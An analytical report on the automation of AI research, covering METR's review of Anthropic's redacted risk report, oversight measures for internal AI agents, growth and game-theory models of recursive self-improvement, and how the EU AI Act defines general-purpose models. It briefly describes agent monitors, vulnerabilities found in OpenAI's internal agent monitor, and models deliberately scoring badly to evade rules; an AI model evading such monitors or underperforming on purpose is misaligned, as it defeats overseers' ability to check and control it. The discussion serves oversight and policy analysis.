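Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of the speed-up, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose where the redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

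Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, since competitors would value an account of what speeds up research. But it applies most strongly to the evidence the public would need to judge how close a company is to automating its research.

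The redactions also hid how close Anthropic's own estimate was to a doubling. In August, the company told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning line.

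Anthropic also had a financial interest in how the findings looked. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, note that the company planned to list its shares on the stock market later in November, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Investors might welcome evidence that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast, but less so if it triggered new safety duties or strengthened the case for regulation, so it is unclear which way the listing would have biased the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

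METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions. That gives it a reason to soften its criticism, so its open complaint about the redactions is more credible.

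### Measures that are still missing

Most published figures describe how much work AI does or how fast models improve. Chan and colleagues argue that whether people can still oversee the process matters just as much. They define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than reviewers can follow, or narrow it by giving reviewers better tools and more time.

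IT之家 summarises a few figures Anthropic has released on oversight of its AI agents. In August the agents made more than a billion decisions, and a monitor that checks actions in advance blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

These figures show how much checking takes place but not how well it works. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses their mistakes. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this.

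To find out how well oversight works, a company would have to recheck finished work and count the errors its reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues recommend such retrospectives but expect them to take more effort than any of their other oversight measures. Easier first steps include listing what agents may do without permission and recording how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. A regulator who wanted to prevent a closed loop would need all of these, because Anthropic's index doesn't show whether a supervisor examines Claude's work carefully or approves everything.

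Data comparing safety research with other AI research is also scarce. If AI doubled the pace of work on capabilities but sped up safety research by only 20%, safeguards would fall further behind even though both had sped up. Chan and colleagues think this is a real danger because progress in safety is harder to measure. They suggest that companies start by running separate tests and staff surveys for the two kinds of work.

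Outsiders can estimate some of the other measures, such as the number of researchers and the distribution of compute, from public sources, but they cannot see how a company divides its compute between safety and capabilities. Anthropic has published a breakdown for one week in July. It cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute, so safety's share of compute understates the effort the company puts into it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR had reached a conclusion.

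## What growth models and race models predict

The case for preventing a closed loop is much stronger if the loop would keep speeding up by itself than if it would soon run out of easy improvements. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before doesn't show which would happen, since a one-off gain could also double the pace. Economists have studied this question with growth models. A separate game theory model addresses whether two rivals would hold back.

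### The growth equation

In economists' usual model of research, the rate of progress depends on how much effort goes in and on how much researchers have already discovered. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI software. A simplified version is

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* · *A*^*φ* · *R*^*λ*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of performance takes half as much compute. *R* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent *φ* describes the effect of past discoveries. If it is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, as researchers use up the easy ideas.

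The two exponents together give the return to research effort:

*r* = *λ* / (1 − *φ*)

*r* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. If *λ* is 0.6 and *φ* is 0.5, then *r* is 1.2, and doubling the input eventually makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research input. If *r* is above 1, the extra input more than doubles efficiency again, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The equation gives the same result, because when *R* is proportional to *A*, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*φ* + *λ* − 1). That rate rises with *A* only if *φ* + *λ* is above 1, which for *φ* below 1 is the same as *r* being above 1.

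Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up even when staff, compute and other outside inputs stay the same. They point out that full automation alone would not guarantee the explosion Good predicted, because each generation might take longer to design than the last.

### Estimates of the return to research

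Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the two outcomes with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled and the same hardware can run two copies. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the third doubling takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months, and progress slows down.

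But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The times add up to eight months, at which point the model predicts infinite progress, which is impossible. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that growth of this kind normally follows an S-shaped curve and slows well before such a point, but nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for automated AI research.

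To estimate *r* from history, researchers compare how fast software improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew. Forethought relies mainly on estimates by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Programs for logic problems such as 3-SAT | 3.5 |

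The estimate for image recognition, the area most relevant to current AI, ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raised the range to between 1 and 4 to allow for gains that these data miss, such as better fine-tuning and new abilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because compute for experiments kept growing in the past but would not grow in the loop they describe. They put the chance of a software-only explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed once AI can do all AI research and that society doesn't intervene.

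Both adjustments are rough judgements, and either is large enough to move the estimate across the critical value of 1, so the historical data are not enough to determine which outcome to expect.

The process could still be dangerous if *r* is below 1. In this model, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold within a year. Forethought considers this roughly comparable to the current pace of progress from software and hardware combined, and it would come when AI could already do all AI research. If *r* is 3, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than five days.

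In Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, the size of an explosion also depends on the initial speed-up from automation and how far software is from its ultimate limits.

Training time could also slow the loop, since a large run can take months. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If the first run took two months and each later one took three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. But gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to make models more capable, so progress would accelerate less quickly.

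### How close current AI is to the threshold

Eth and Davidson start from full automation, which may be some way off. A simple model by Kwa, which METR published in February 2026, predicts 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether today's partial automation is already enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

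1. The return to research, *r*. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The gain in capability from better algorithms. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The extra research effort that each point provides, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

With *r* at 1, reaching the threshold requires each doubling of efficiency to double research effort, so each point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. To estimate how close AI is, Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points by which models had improved since February 2025. The result is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

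The conclusion depends heavily on the first quantity. In one estimate they cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would put *r* at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But if the true uplift were only twofold, the gain would be about 4% per point, below even the 7% threshold.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold in the near future. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a METR note about the paper. They don't find any of the reasons to expect a fizzle overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

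Even if AI crossed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI can improve only some of the algorithms. A kernel that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can get at most twice as fast. The algorithms that AI can't yet improve also limit the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes. The acceleration might also be confined to skills that are easy to test, which would help with optimising code but do much less for the wider economy.

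### The compute objection

The most serious objection to a software-only explosion is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. A million AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose the two are equally important, and write *L* for labour and *K* for research compute, both starting at 1. Then

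output = (½ *K*^*ρ* + ½ *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

If *σ* is 0.5, then *ρ* is −1. Ten times the labour with the same compute gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times the output. Unlimited labour gives only twice the output, because the compute term stays at 0.5. Amdahl's law gives the same figures when AI takes over half the work. If *σ* is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, so ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the output, and output has no upper limit.

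| Elasticity *σ* | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Economists call the inputs complements if *σ* is below 1 and substitutes if *σ* is above 1. Whitfill and Wu show that if the inputs are complements, explosive growth on fixed compute requires *φ* to be above 1. A constant number of human researchers would then already produce ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. But their result concerns the long run. If *σ* is 0.8, research could still become up to 16 times as productive before limited compute prevented further gains, which could be enough to outpace any regulator.

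Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from how companies respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58, which would mean that compute is not a serious bottleneck.

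They then changed one assumption to allow for the possibility that useful experiments must grow as frontier models do. This version counts how many experiments near the size of the latest model a company can afford. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

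The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of frontier experiments, one of the two inputs they wanted to study, never changes in their data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the result, but a ratio that changed over the years could distort both estimates.

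Forethought gives several replies to the objection. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A large AI workforce could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on methods such as prompting that need few large runs.

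The first reply fails if experiments have to keep pace with the frontier. Better algorithms then make the experiments and the frontier model more powerful in the same proportion, so a company can run no more frontier-scale experiments than before. The other two replies are stronger, but there is evidence that small experiments miss something. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic progress was faster at large scale (2.5-fold a year) than at small scale (1.5-fold). Some improvements may therefore be of little use until a company has more compute.

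Compute won't stay fixed in practice, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. This loop is slower than a software-only loop, and opponents of new data centres can obstruct it. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The elasticity also affects how well limits on compute would work. If compute and labour are strong complements, limiting a company's compute would also limit how much AI could speed up the company's research, and who owns the chips would matter a great deal. If the two are good substitutes, such a limit would do much less, and Forethought warns that fast software progress could quickly make compute-based rules outdated.

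### Data that would narrow the range

Companies could settle much of this with figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much compute has been used to train models since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving, and how research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Spending on agents seems to be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not, the return is lower than the calibration assumes.

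Measuring the elasticity requires an experiment. A company could give randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, though their answers would be guesses. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, researchers and compute are complements.

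### Conitzer's game between two rivals

Growth models leave out the decision to start. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models it as a game between two parties, such as companies or countries, who each choose whether to begin recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1 and gives the other no benefit. Each process also causes an expected damage *d*, which both parties suffer equally. If the damages add up, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

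| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2*d*, 1 − 2*d* | 1 − *d*, −*d* |
| A holds back | −*d*, 1 − *d* | 0, 0 |

A gains 1 − *d* by starting, whatever B does, so A starts if *d* is below 1. But A bears only half of the harm it causes. When *d* is between ½ and 1, the two parties are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both start and both end up worse off than if neither had.

Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which two processes are no more dangerous than one. This would be the case if recursive self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. The outcomes for his three example values are:

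| Expected damage *d* | Damages add up | Two processes are no worse than one |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Both start and gain ½ | Both start and gain ¾ |
| ¾ | Both start and lose ½ | Both start and gain ¼ |
| 1½ | Neither starts | Either neither starts, or both start and lose ½ |

The bottom right case is a Stag Hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate only if the other does. Conitzer compares it to two tenants in a house that may be highly flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but if one does, the other may as well light them too. He thinks the real situation is somewhere between his two extremes.

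The two games call for different agreements. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each party gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so the agreement needs penalties. In a Stag Hunt, neither wants to start alone, so reliable evidence that the other has not started could be enough. But both parties must agree about the danger. If one believes *d* is ¼ and the other believes it is 1½, the optimist starts whatever the other does. If a second party starting adds no further risk, the pessimist then does better by starting too.

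The game leaves out the prize for being first, an important feature of a real race, because starting is worth the same whether or not the rival has started. Starting is also a single decision in the game, while companies automate research gradually. Conitzer suggests that a clearly defined red line could make starting a more distinct choice.

Nobody knows how to measure *d*. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group, at an event run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws in software to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants had quite different outcomes in mind.

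## Where narrow AI ends and general AI begins

A red line like the one Conitzer suggests needs wording that officials can apply. The sceptics' third premise is that nobody can write such wording for general AI, because no sharp boundary separates it from narrow AI. People usually classify a system by how developers built it, how many tasks it does well, or what its owners use it for. Each of these criteria gives a different answer for AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving other programs.

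### AlphaEvolve as a test case

For older systems, the way a system was built is a good guide to whether it is narrow or general. DeepMind trained AlphaGo only on the board game Go and AlphaDev only on short programming routines, and neither could do anything else. AlphaEvolve is general by the same standard, because it uses Gemini, which learned from a vast range of material, to write its proposals. But broad training does not guarantee broad ability. A developer can take a model that learned from much of the internet and specialise it until all it does well is transcribe speech.

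AlphaEvolve is narrow if judged by its use, because it is used only to raise the score of a program that someone gives it. Use also matters most to a regulator of AI R&D automation. However, a company can change how it uses a system in an afternoon without anyone outside noticing. Google's engineers applied AlphaEvolve to both data-centre scheduling and Gemini's training, and they mainly had to change the program and the scoring function.

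AlphaEvolve's abilities fall somewhere between narrow and general AI. It has improved results in pure mathematics, scheduling and circuit design, but it can only work on problems where a program can score the answer.

A regulator who tests ability also has to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole system built around it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the whole system, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and people never use the model alone. The paper acknowledges that a model will then seem to become more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, even though the model itself has not changed.

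The software around a model can greatly affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which an AI has to work out unfamiliar games without instructions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that OpenAI's Astra model scored 62.7% with the test organiser's software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which gave it a better memory. If a legal threshold lay between those scores, a programmer could move a system above it without changing the model.

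### Definitions based on ability

The best-known formal definition is by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over all computable environments *μ*. *V* is the reward that agent *π* can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. An agent that is perfect in one environment with a 10-bit description, and useless everywhere else, scores 1/1,024. A high score requires success in many environments.

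Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can compute *K* in general. The score also rises smoothly, and no value marks the start of general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still treat machine intelligence as a continuum. The sceptics are right that this definition gives no natural boundary between narrow and general AI.

In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a more practical scheme called "Levels of AGI", which rates performance and generality separately. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the scheme's definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". The thresholds compare AI with skilled adults. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel,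 a "Competent" general system must reach the 50th percentile on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. AlphaGo counts as Virtuoso Narrow AI, while the language models of 2024 were only "Emerging AGI".

The scheme has six levels of performance but only two of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes the narrow column as covering a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and the general column as covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Many systems fit neither description well, so the paper adds a "broad" column between them. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected to the two-way split and proposed five levels of generality. Extra levels describe systems better, but they do not help a legislator much, because a law would still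 have to pick one boundary and each new boundary is as unclear as the old one.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, replaced levels with a score. They define AGI as an AI at least equal to a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. Their score covers ten abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points:

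| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total depends on a debatable choice of weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that high scores elsewhere can hide a zero in memory. A system that retained nothing between sessions could still score 90. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, write that a system is arguably only as capable as its weakest part, although Khoja helped to devise the score. If the weakest ability set the total, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, whereas the existing weights put GPT-5 more than halfway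 to AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their project page in August 2026. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that some public model would score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

Newer models have overtaken GPT-5 at reasoning about new problems. In March 2026, leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, as Harvey (2026) reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. But whether a model seems general can depend heavily on the test. On the same list, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, two points behind the leaders, but 2.6% on the third.

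Burnell and colleagues would test a system on ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition, and compare it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They would report the results as a profile instead of a single total. A system might, for example, do better than 90% of the adults at reasoning but only 20% at learning. An official would learn more from this profile than from a single total, but good tests do not yet exist for several of the faculties.

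These measures also include many abilities that are irrelevant to automating AI R&D. A system that could not hear would lose 10 points on Hendrycks and colleagues' score but could write training code just as well as one that could. A regulator who waited for a system to qualify as AGI might act years after AI had taken over most AI research.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares model rankings across 17 benchmarks and finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. This might suggest that generality is a real, measurable property that a law could rely on.

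Researchers have studied the pattern with factor analysis and related methods, which look for a weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. One such combination usually dominates:

- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it captured 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks.
- Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks.
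- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found about half, in a collection that included video and computer-use tests.

A common factor can describe how models differ from one another without showing how much any of them can do. Suppose someone gave 100 chess programs ten different chess tests. The strong programs would do better on all ten, and a single factor would explain most of the variation in their scores, but every program would still be narrow.

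Progress over time also inflates the factor. If developers improved mathematics and legal knowledge by separate efforts every year, newer models would beat older ones at both, and the two scores would rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns about this effect. In Zhu's data, release dates explain about half of the variation in the main factor. When he removed the effect of dates, the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 75% to 60%, though the uncertainty range included no fall at all. Krakauer made a similar correction, and his figure fell from 90% to 77%. A substantial common factor therefore remains among models of the same age.

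It is not known why AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves everything, with a "contingent" one, in which customers want many skills and developers pay to improve each of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Two other possible explanations are that all the models learned from similar data, as Krakauer suggests, and that many benchmarks test the same thing.

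Some evidence suggests that models have separate skills. Epoch AI found a weaker second pattern that it called "Claudiness", because Claude models were good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. Zhu tried to predict each model's results on four tests of professional and agent work from its other results. A plain average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small advantage disappeared when he used a different family of prediction methods. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI, which makes it difficult to place people and models on one scale of ability. Even *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's own index, says that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do.

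None of these studies can show where the boundary between narrow and general AI lies, because their data come almost entirely from general-purpose language models. Most of the tests could not be run on AlphaDev at all. The common factor can still be used to rank general-purpose models by overall capability, which is useful for a rule aimed at frontier models. However, a developer could train a model to score badly in order to avoid such a rule.

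### Drexler's services and Aguirre's combination

Even a perfect test of single systems might miss general ability that is spread over many of them. K. Eric Drexler made this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers automate particular tasks, and each automated task becomes a service that other programs can call.
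2. Building a new AI service is itself a set of tasks, such as collecting data, choosing a design and testing the result.
3. Services can therefore take over the work of building services.
4. A collection that can produce a service for any new task has general ability, even if every part of it is narrow.

On this view, AI technology could improve recursively without any system improving itself. For example, chips designed with a layout program might help train a coding model, which might then help someone write a better layout program.

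Drexler thought such a collection would be easier to control than a single general agent, because each part would have a limited task. But if a law had regulators test one system at a time, they would find nothing general. How serious this problem is depends on whether developers build general ability out of narrow parts, and so far they mostly have not. Epoch AI notes that language models trained on ordinary web text overtook the specialised systems that used to lead in language tasks. AlphaEvolve does combine separate parts, but one of them is a general-purpose model, so a law could cover such systems by regulating the model.

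Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, suggests a different target for regulation in *Keep The Future Human*. He treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and would apply the strictest rules only to systems that have all three. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable at one task and does not act by itself. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. Both could continue under lighter rules, as could closely supervised AI that helps people design AI.

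Aguirre's rule has a clear advantage over a rule on generality alone, because a borderline case on one property matters less if the system plainly lacks another. Its weak point is autonomy, which is easy to add. Anyone can put a language model in a loop with tools, and the Darwin Gödel Machine became much better at programming through changes to the code around a fixed model. A general and intelligent model released without autonomy may gain it from the first customer who writes such a loop. An enforceable version of the rule would therefore have to restrict very capable general models before anyone made them autonomous, and Aguirre also proposes a cap on compute.

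### How the European Union draws the line

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already defines general-purpose AI models and places duties on their providers. Such a model must display "significant generality", be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and be suitable for use in many other products. The definition applies however the provider sells the model. If Google offered Gemini only as a part of AlphaEvolve, Gemini would still be a general-purpose model, so officials would not need to decide whether AlphaEvolve itself is narrow.

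The definition does not specify how many tasks count as a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that a precise list of tasks is not feasible. Instead, they treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but prefers it because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

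The threshold of 10²³ FLOP is roughly the computation developers use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or part of a word), so such a model would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the consultation draft had suggested 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised the figure because the smaller models in its examples came from universities and non-profits doing research, and it did not think the law should cover them.

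The indicator can be overruled in either direction. The guidelines work through ten examples:

| Example | Training compute | Meets the indicator? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model trained on a broad range of data | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Probably |
| Text model that cannot do many tasks well | 10²² FLOP | No | No |
| Transcribing speech | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No |
| Reading text aloud | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No |
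| Sharpening images; repairing images (two examples) | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No |
| Generating music; generating sound effects (two examples) | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No |
| Playing chess or video games | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |

The indicator correctly classifies only four of the Commission's ten examples. In the other six, someone has to notice that the model does just one kind of task. The Commission chose the examples to explain the exceptions, so this is not an error rate, and most of them are easy to judge. The two image examples are odd because the guidelines count them as meeting the indicator, although sharpening or repairing an image is not the same as generating one from text.

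The narrow search programs that have helped design AI fall clearly outside the definition. AlphaDev is the most interesting case, because it writes code and the Commission counts code as text. If all 528 processors and workers in its training had run for two days at 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, a high speed for one core of an AI chip, the total would be about 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. AlphaDev also does too few things to count as general.

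Frontier models clearly count as general-purpose AI. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not?* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the compute threshold and 126 more that may be above it. Officials can keep track of a few hundred models. The hard cases would be models near the threshold with a middling range of skills, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* stresses that the threshold is an indicator, "not an absolute rule".

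The Act's definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and this exception matters more for AI R&D automation than any of these borderline cases. According to the FAQ, a model counts as on the market if a company uses it internally for a process that is essential to a product or service for others. Lawyers could argue over whether that includes a model used only to help develop the next one. A provider might run a closed loop for months on a model that is general by any definition, and could argue that the law did not yet apply.

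### From a vague boundary to an unenforceable law

Generality is a matter of degree, as the sceptics say, but that alone doesn't prevent a law from using it. Nobody becomes mature on a particular birthday, yet laws that set the age of adulthood at 18 work well because officials can check a date of birth and people can't change theirs. A cut-off on any continuum needs to rest on something officials can check, and it needs to be hard to get under while still doing what the law is meant to control.

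Many cut-offs are easy to evade at first. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some customers split large sums into smaller deposits. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report. The European Commission's guidelines close a similar gap for AI models. Developers alter models in so many ways that it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, so the guidelines treat everything a provider does after the start of the main training run as work on the same model. This means a provider cannot escape the rules by calling each stage of training a new model.

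Developers still have other ways to stay under a compute threshold. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have extra duties, and Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* warns that developers may optimise their models to stay below that figure instead of making them safer. Better algorithms make this easier each year. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls three- to sixfold each year. At that rate, a company that cut its training compute to a tenth would need 1.3 to 2.1 years to regain the same ability.

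A delay of more than a year is a serious disadvantage for a company that competes at the frontier, but it may hardly affect one that is content to follow. If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, a fixed compute threshold also gives only temporary protection, because reaching that level will eventually take less compute than the threshold allows. The Commission can revise its figures, but it would have to keep doing so.

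People who start from someone else's model can avoid a provider's duties much more easily. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on those duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The agents in PostTrainBench had one GPU for ten hours. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, that is at most 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a thousandth of what would trigger the rule even for a model at the 10²³ FLOP threshold. The rule sensibly spares small developers, but it also means the Act does very little to restrict AI-assisted work on small open-weight models.

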